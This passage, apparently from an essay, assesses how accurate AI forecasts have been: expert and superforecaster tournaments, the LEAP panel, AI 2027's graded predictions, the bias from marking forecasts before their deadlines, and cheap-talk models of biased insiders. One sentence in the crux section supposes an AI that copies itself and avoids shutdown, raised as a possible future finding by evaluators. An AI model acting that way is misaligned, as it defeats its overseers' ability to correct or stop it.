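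Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

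The individual participants, though, did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the assumption of no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

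The institute had also hoped that the short-range questions would show whose views on the distant future to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2025 and their estimates of the risks from AI and other threats by 2100 were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were about as worried about the rest of the century as the least accurate.

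### Did the experts know more about AI?

The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did, perhaps because they understood it better, or perhaps because experts expect faster progress in every technology. If the second explanation is right, their forecasts would look good whenever a technology beat expectations and bad whenever one fell short, which is what happened in the tournament.

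The experts' individual AI forecasts also seem to reflect a general expectation of faster progress. Both groups thought the QuALITY score was the most likely of the four results and the Olympiad gold the least likely, and the experts' probabilities were higher for all four, by a fairly steady factor. Special knowledge should have made the experts better at telling which advances were coming, but the four results can't test this because they all came true. The 2022 survey, which covered many more milestones, suggests that AI researchers were poor at it.

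The AI specialists and the hydrogen specialists were mostly different people, and the AI specialists may have had good reasons for their optimism. Published research already showed that models improved steadily with more computing power, and someone who took it seriously in 2022 would have expected higher scores. The accuracy of a hydrogen specialist's forecast depended on electricity prices and on whether companies built factories, and knowledge of the chemistry does little to predict either. People may also choose a field partly because they expect it to succeed. If so, specialists in every field would be too optimistic on average, and those in AI would have been lucky in their choice.

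Four results in AI and two in green technology are too few to decide between these explanations. If the experts understood AI better, a listener should favour their AI forecasts over superforecasters' when the two groups disagree. If they are just optimists, she should first look for separate evidence that the field is moving quickly, and their opinion would add little to that evidence.

### A standing panel

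In June 2025 the institute began asking a larger group new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, which recruited 339 experts of the kind that governments consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

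Experts expect faster progress than the public. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, compared with the public's 22%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, they tended to expect slower progress.

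Forecasts also hardly varied between types of expert. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar answers, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This makes it less likely that technical knowledge of AI is what separates experts from the public, since most economists don't have it. (Economists who agree to answer questions about AI every month may follow the subject unusually closely.)

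Most of the panel also rejects the company leaders' much shorter timelines. The industry members again answered much like the rest, though some work at the same companies. The chief executives may hold unusual views even among their colleagues, or staff's private information may make little difference to forecasts for 2030 and 2040.

Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In a widely quoted LEAP result, experts on average gave 23% to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI reaches roughly the level that some company leaders predict. But they were forecasting which scenario the panel would later say was closest to reality, not whether the rapid scenario would happen. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

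### Who was too slow

By autumn 2026, AI progress had exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared 18 months of predictions with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts behind this ranking, including two from the panel's publications.

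| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
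| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, and a model reached it soon after the survey closed. But a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. The new model solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, though between them they had solved three. (Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 higher still, at 53%, perhaps because the set of problems changes.)

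Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but models had passed 40% by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his mistake. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. Second, he misjudged the shape of the curve. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that keeps doubling will soon be high.

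His ranking has weaknesses because he chose the forecasts himself and scored some of them before their deadlines. Before its deadline, a forecast can be proved too slow but not too fast. His claim that almost everyone was too slow also doesn't fit a group that made its predictions around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives results for 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of fixing software bugs (they forecast 88%, and the best score was about 81%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (they forecast 62%, and models reached 82%).

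Public information was enough to forecast 2025 roughly correctly. But respondents to Epoch AI's survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Someone can expect test scores to rise sharply and still believe that high scores have little to do with replacing human workers. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose long-range forecasts were right.

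A forecasting record also includes how forecasters revise their views after a surprise. In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. Superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters had been more wrong about AI than experts, and their larger shift closed about half the gap between the two groups.

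In the same survey, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, which was 24 years away. The researchers' date had also been 24 years away in 2023, but the two surveys defined the goal differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

### The mathematics nobody expected

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In 2016 the researchers in Grace's survey predicted that AI would first prove theorems good enough for a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they predicted 2037. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time of the survey.

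LEAP's experts were bolder the following summer but disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. The experts' figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027.

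In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the proof, released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

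The proof came less than two years after the survey, in which the researchers' median forecast was 30 years. It may not strictly count as AI solving a problem, which is what the survey asked about, because Alpöge and Claude worked on it together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Even if this proof is excluded, the forecast was wrong, because by October AI had already solved hundreds of other important open problems.

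Alexander writes about "Platt's Law", named after the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that people tend to put transformative AI about 30 years away whenever they make the forecast. Thirty years is close enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that nobody asks which current research will lead to transformative AI.

A few people with good connections did better. In July 2025 former Google CEO Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus later called "pure fantasy". The head of Google DeepMind had also said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. LEAP panel members who gave high probabilities cited this remark, while those who gave low ones ignored or dismissed it. Neither group could check it, but the members who gave it some weight made better forecasts. The solutions came from OpenAI and Anthropic, though, so the remark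 was a better guide to progress in the field than to what DeepMind would do.

One surprising result would be weak evidence against the cautious forecasters, since events with a 7% chance do happen. The evidence is stronger because forecasts from the 2022 survey, the tournament and the panel's questions on mathematics and programming were all wrong in the same direction.

### Company leaders and a former insider

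Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to the city official's engineer, his "five years" would mean five to 15 years. But Todd based the rule on past short-term forecasts, mostly about what models could do, and nobody has tested it on a forecast about office work.

A stricter method is to check whether each prediction came true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does this for 11 prominent predictions, five of which had a verdict by September 2026. The only success was the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. The failures were Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, a forecast by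 Dario Amodei about computer code, and advice from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to stop training radiologists.

One out of five sounds much worse than "slightly too optimistic", partly because a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a failure in the ledger and a near miss for Todd. The ledger also covers only the loudest predictions, which people probably remember because they were extreme. Lateness doesn't excuse all of the failures, though. When Hinton gave his advice in 2016, he thought AI would do better than radiologists within about five years, but hospitals are still training them. He knew as much as anyone about how machines recognise images, but a radiologist's job includes much more than recognising images.

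Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant. Across all the world's programmers, the forecast was wrong, and the ledger marks it as missed. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

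The forecast fits Todd's rule fairly well if it was about AI companies, but badly if it was about everyone, which is how a listener in March 2025 would naturally have understood it. Amodei could see how his own staff worked and may have assumed that other programmers would soon work the same way. It would have helped to ask him which programmers he meant and how to count the code.

The scenario *AI 2027* is much easier to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published it with several colleagues in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had more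 data and raised the figure to about 75%. Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

At 65% of the pace, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on others:

- The best score on a test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario had a company reach that value.
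- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had only $38 billion for the largest company.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they average. The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. The mean across individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but they thought these were worse measures and used the lower figure.

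AI 2027's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too fast, but this does not show that the rest of the scenario will happen a little late. Its boldest claim, that AI will go from fully automating programming to superintelligence in about a year, cannot be tested yet. If everything ran at 65% of the predicted pace, this stage would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its authors expected computing power to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the stage to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They also disagree about when it will start. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

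### What did not happen

Meanwhile, the wider economy changed little. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of it would probably carry on as normal for a while, and he reports no large effects on GDP or employment. In late 2025 Murphy and colleagues described the overall effect on jobs as small, though they cited evidence of fewer openings for beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo saw no sign that AI was raising productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

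Most forecasters had expected this, so it does little to distinguish the groups. It counts mainly against the few who predicted fast change at work, such as Altman in his forecast about agents. The superforecasters' general caution also looks better here than it does on benchmarks. They were wrong about what AI could do by 2025 and 2026, but their forecasts would have been a reasonable guide for planning around the economy of those years.

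The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models are becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but become useful more slowly, at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is an exception. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey were unusually bullish about AI, yet they expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Customers were clearly finding uses for the models, but even $100 billion a year is a small fraction of one percent of the world economy, so revenue can exceed every forecast without noticeably changing GDP.

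Jobs are harder to interpret because factors other than AI also affect them. When LEAP asked its panel in late 2025, about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies had a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panel members attributed the drop to AI and others to the broader economy. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%.

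The city official's question about her clerks is more like this one than like a question about a benchmark. Neither the engineer's side nor the academics' side has much of a record of forecasting such questions.

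## Why these forecasts are hard to check

Suppose the engineer gives a 60% chance that software will take over the clerks' work within five years, and five years later the clerks are still doing it. This doesn't prove him wrong, because he gave that outcome a 40% chance. Software can take over this work only once, so nobody can check how often his 60% forecasts of it come true.

A single outcome is still some evidence about which forecaster to trust. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Suppose a company leader gives the same event 50%. If it happens, a listener should multiply her odds in favour of the leader by five (0.5 / 0.1). If it doesn't, she should multiply her odds in favour of the researchers by only 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5).

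Most of the forecasts are for dates much later than 2027. The official has to decide about retraining now, and many of her clerks will have retired before anyone can check a forecast for 2047.

People's accuracy on short-range questions may be a poor guide to their accuracy on long-range ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a certain exam and badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence. The results so far give little reason to assume that the skill carries over. In both the 2022 tournament and the survey by Epoch AI, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's long-range views.

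All of this would be true even if everyone agreed on what they were forecasting.

### What counts as arrival

The researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was put. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 researchers when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

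The forecast dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every job were 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do all the tasks that make up a job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

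In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also have answered the question about jobs by guessing when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. If they were guessing about adoption, the 2116 date is closer to what the official wants to know, though it covers surgeons as well as clerks.

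Even with the definition fixed, the answers depended on the format of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. They asked the other half how likely it was to be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that beat people at every task, the forecast for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts.

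Question format affects answers even more when probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some other events as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

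A change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative than the forecast date from either one. For example, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Question format can't explain that shift, because both surveys used both formats.

Vague wording also lets a forecaster decide afterwards what counts as success. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that the report does not define AGI. The expert panel LEAP defines it as AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person, and the panel's median date is 2050. Next year Benaich could declare success under an easier definition while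 LEAP's experts still expected AGI to be decades away.

Unlike most forecasters, Benaich grades his predictions. According to Lee, he marked two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and his rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. This is a good rule, but it can't be applied to a forecast like "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

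Sceptics too can change the test after the fact. Someone who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem could respond to the Navier-Stokes solution of September 2026 by saying that the real test was always whether AI could found a new branch of mathematics. Similarly, the engineer could say in five years that he meant the clerks' tasks and never their jobs. The official should ask him now what she would see in her office if he were right, and write down his answer.

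A question that is easy to settle may no longer be the one people care about. Sarma and colleagues note that public forecasting sites such as Metaculus need concrete tests to decide when AGI has arrived, and that a narrow test is easier to meet than the broad idea behind it. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the same forecasters would probably give later dates for AGI in the broader sense.

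### Marking the forecasts too soon

Unlike an election, an earthquake or a technical milestone can come at any time. If a question is about whether something will happen by the end of 2030, it can be settled as "yes" on any day before then, but as "no" only once 2030 is over. Among such questions, every one settled by 2026 will therefore be a "yes". Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that this can make good forecasts look bad.

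Suppose 100 milestones each have a true 50% chance of happening within eight years, with that chance spread evenly over the period. A perfect forecaster would give each one a 50% chance. The table shows what someone scoring the forecasts would find on average.

| When the marker looks | Happened | Failed | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 4 years | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| After 7 years | 44 | 0 | 56 |
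| After 8 years | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening by a certain deadline. Four years later, 25 have happened, and none can have failed because the deadline hasn't passed. If a scorer counts only the settled questions, all of her forecasts have come true, and she wrongly appears too cautious. If he counts the open questions as failures, only 25% have come true, and she wrongly appears too bold.

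In practice the effect is usually smaller because markers mix old and new questions. Suppose the marker adds 100 other forecasts of 50% whose deadlines have passed, half of which came true. He now has 75 successes among 125 settled questions, or 60%, so the perfect forecaster still looks too cautious.

Lehmann simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. He checked her calibration at ten points in time. Her forecasts seemed too low at every check except the last, when every deadline had passed.

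He then looked for the same effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events that the site had settled by August 2024. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after that date. They had happened early, like the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which one question had allowed until September 2026. Including these 35 raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. That is a small shift, but the 35 events were less than 2% of the sample. (Metaculus corrects for the problem in its own published record.)

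A scorecard for AI can have a much larger share of forecasts that can't be judged yet. When Todd published his in October 2026, several of the forecasts were for the end of that year. Some had already proved too low. Todd thought the one that might prove too high was his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading companies, but nobody could confirm that until the year ended.

The bias also affects comparisons between groups, because it favours whoever gives the highest probabilities. Suppose a reckless forecaster says "90%" for all 100 milestones. On the 25 that have happened after four years, his Brier score is 0.01 and the perfect forecaster's is 0.25, so he looks much better. After eight years his score is 0.41 and hers is still 0.25. Part of the evidence that superforecasters were slower than AI experts has this weakness.

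Comparisons that use only forecasts whose deadlines have passed avoid this problem. For 2025, most of LEAP's forecasters underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI's help, respondents to Epoch AI's survey were about right on average, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* had predicted progress that was too fast. These results are more mixed than Todd's headline implies.

The bias also can't explain the number of early surprises. By the time Alexander graded the researchers' 2022 forecasts, AI had reached eight milestones that they had given less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Even if they had rated all 32 milestones in the survey that unlikely, about three at most should have happened by then if their forecasts were well calibrated. The eight aren't independent, since better language models account for several of them, but the researchers probably did underestimate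 the pace of progress.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about technology, unlike one about rain, can influence whether it comes true by changing what people fund, build or forbid. Social scientists call this reflexivity.

The best-known example is Moore's law, the chipmakers' forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. By the 1990s the American chip industry was using it as the baseline for joint plans, and firms, investors and governments arranged their spending around it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who made the original observation, as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies expected that if they fell behind that pace, they would lose to competitors that kept up.

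AI forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. A claim that AGI is five years away may attract money and researchers that bring it closer. People who cite this investment as independent evidence for the forecast are partly counting the same opinion twice. Predictions of slow progress can also come true by discouraging the investment the technology needs.

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If an expert says that AI will probably cause a disaster, and governments respond by making it safer, the disaster may not happen. The expert will then look wrong, even if the warning is why the disaster was avoided. Forecasters can partly address this by making conditional forecasts, for example by giving one probability if spending keeps growing and another if governments restrict it. A change in policy then doesn't count against them. But only one of the two conditions will come about,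 so nobody will be able to check the other forecast.

### Dates, milestones and juries

To avoid the problem of early marking, Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year. In 2008 the US Geological Survey forecast the chance of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 had been below 10%. This earthquake alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast also covers other areas and runs until 2038. If the agency had published a probability for each year, anyone could compare the number of earthquakes so far with the number it expected by now. In the example of the 100 milestones, the forecaster would have correctly said that 25 should happen in the first four years.

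Grace's surveys come close to this, since each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities and the organisers fit a curve to them. But the curve depends on the format of the question, as the difference between 17 and 34 years shows. And for a single event such as AGI, each year that passes without it is only weak evidence against a forecast that it will arrive soon.

Intermediate milestones provide more results to check, which is why *AI 2027* was easier to grade than most forecasts. Even so, the forecasters had to decide what they had predicted. They had published a graph of how long a programming task AI would be able to complete, but its curve contained a mistake. By February 2026, real progress was running at 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures, though a less careful forecaster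 could have reported only the flattering one.

A milestone may also stop measuring what people chose it to measure. Sarma and colleagues describe a test in which researchers removed some answer options from a well-known multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 filled in the missing option correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions during training. A forecaster who predicted a high score on that exam could be right for a reason largely unrelated to the abilities the exam was supposed to test.

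Outsiders can at least check a forecast's reasoning before its outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models of AI timelines, look for errors in their code or see how their results change under other assumptions. Such a review could catch a faulty curve before people rely on it, though it can't show that a forecast is right.

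When an outcome is too broad for a simple test, organisers can ask people to predict how others will later judge it, as LEAP did with its question about three scenarios for 2030. This method doesn't require an exact definition of the outcome. But it measures expected judgements rather than the probability of an event, as the Forecasting Research Institute clarified when it revised its report. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still put 23% on the "rapid" scenario because she expects 23% of the judges to choose it.

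Juries also reward people for knowing their colleagues' opinions, and a panel whose members share a mistake can keep rewarding it. Researchers may not know those opinions well anyway. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, forecasts varied widely, but only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about timing.

### Eight weeks of argument

People who disagree about a distant event can look for a nearer one, often called a crux, whose outcome would change their minds. If they agree on a crux in advance, neither side can easily explain the result away.

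In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Eleven participants were worried experts suggested by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

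The institute asked them to find questions, mostly with answers by 2030, that would most change each side's estimate for 2100. In its example, a person who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of a certain result by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must be 25%, or she should already have changed her mind. In a good crux, the two possible estimates are far apart.

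The median worried expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that their changes had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out, and they thought warnings were starting to make catastrophe less likely.

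Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. If no such abilities appeared after years of progress, the worried experts would become somewhat less worried. But the institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

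The worried experts and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work. They were also fairly close on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried experts and 30% for the sceptics. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

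A good forecasting record on benchmarks settles little about catastrophe, partly because the participants did not think that most progress in AI's abilities, or its economic effects over the next few years, would change their minds about it. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried experts from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. The two groups can therefore accept the same test scores and still disagree about the risk.

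The project included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most experts would respond. Better cruxes may also exist. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, and it will then be clearer which side forecast the decade better. The institute leaves open how much that should count when judging each side's estimates for 2100.

### Knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting

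Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers have no proven skill at forecasting, and that superforecasters, who do, lack the researchers' knowledge of the subject. They conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's forecasts about AGI.

The 2026 record gives some support for leaning towards the experts on what AI will be able to do in a few years, though less than the raw scores suggest. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, but all four events came true, which favours the group that gave higher probabilities. Todd's ranking supports the same conclusion, but it relies partly on forecasts that had not yet been resolved.

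It also shows that both groups underestimated the pace of progress, which mattered more to a listener than which group to trust. Someone who trusted only the experts would have given those four results a 25% chance, and someone who trusted only the superforecasters would have given them 10%, so both would have been surprised. A listener who noticed this slowness in 2023 and raised both forecasts would have gained more than one who found the ideal weights for combining them.

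The RAND finding still holds for AGI, because the only AGI forecasts that have come due are those that predicted it too early. The choice of weights can matter a great deal for such forecasts. Averaging the 20% and 0.12% from the institute's project with equal weight on the two groups gives a risk of about 10%. Giving the mostly superforecaster group three times as much weight as the experts lowers the result to about 5%, while giving the experts three times as much weight raises it to about 15%. Nothing that happened by the end of 2026 shows which of these weights is right.

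## Commercial incentives and who becomes an insider

The engineer's company sells software to offices. If the official believes his five-year forecast, her city may become a customer and his shares may rise. She has to work out how much she can learn from him when he benefits if she believes him.

### What an interested speaker can convey

The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows something and a listener who has to act on it in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Economists call the speaker's words cheap talk when he loses nothing by saying them and the listener can't check them.

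Suppose the engineer knows what share of the clerks' work his company's next product will be able to do. To the official, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She wants her belief to match the truth, but the engineer wants it to be 0.1 too high. That would bring a bigger order, while a much higher belief would leave her badly disappointed and she wouldn't renew. If the truth is t and her belief is a, she wants to minimize (a − t)² and he wants to minimize (a − t − b)², where b is his bias of 0.1.

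Subtracting 0.1 from whatever he says would work if he were a sincere optimist, like the engineer whose forecasts were always three years too early. But a calculating speaker who expects her to subtract 0.1 will add 0.2, and if he expects her to subtract 0.2 he will add 0.3, so no exact figure he gives can be credible.

A rough statement can be credible even when the insider would like to exaggerate. Suppose he says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and his listener then believes the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.25 and he would like her to believe 0.35, saying "above" would leave her 0.3 too high, while "below" leaves her only 0.2 too low, so he tells the truth.

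The dividing line, c, has to be at 0.3. If the truth is exactly c, he must be indifferent between the two messages, so the belief he would like, c + b, must lie halfway between c/2 and (1 + c)/2. This gives:

c = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, c is 0.3. When the bias reaches 0.25, c is 0, so the lower range disappears and she learns nothing from what he says.

Smaller biases allow finer distinctions. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, where b is the bias. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which total 1.2 and don't fit between 0 and 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, shows that in general p different messages are possible only if 2p(p − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 therefore allows up to seven messages, and a bias of 0.05 allows up to three.

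Even a choice of two messages makes the official's estimate much more accurate. Her average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083, before the engineer speaks and 0.031 afterwards, a reduction of 63%. But if he tells her "0.9", she should conclude only that the true value is above 0.3 and estimate it at 0.65.

Officials should also avoid deciding in advance that everything AI companies say is noise, because this could help bring about a "babbling" outcome. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that the cheap-talk model always has such an outcome, in which the listener ignores the speaker and the speaker has no reason to make his words depend on the facts.

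Some speakers want the listener to believe as much as possible, whatever the truth is. A founder seeking money may be close to this. His answer to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to invest, carries no information because he would say the same thing whatever he knew. He may still be credible about comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The official could ask the engineer which of the clerks' tasks software will take over first. She can trust that answer more than the date he predicts, provided his company would profit equally from any order.

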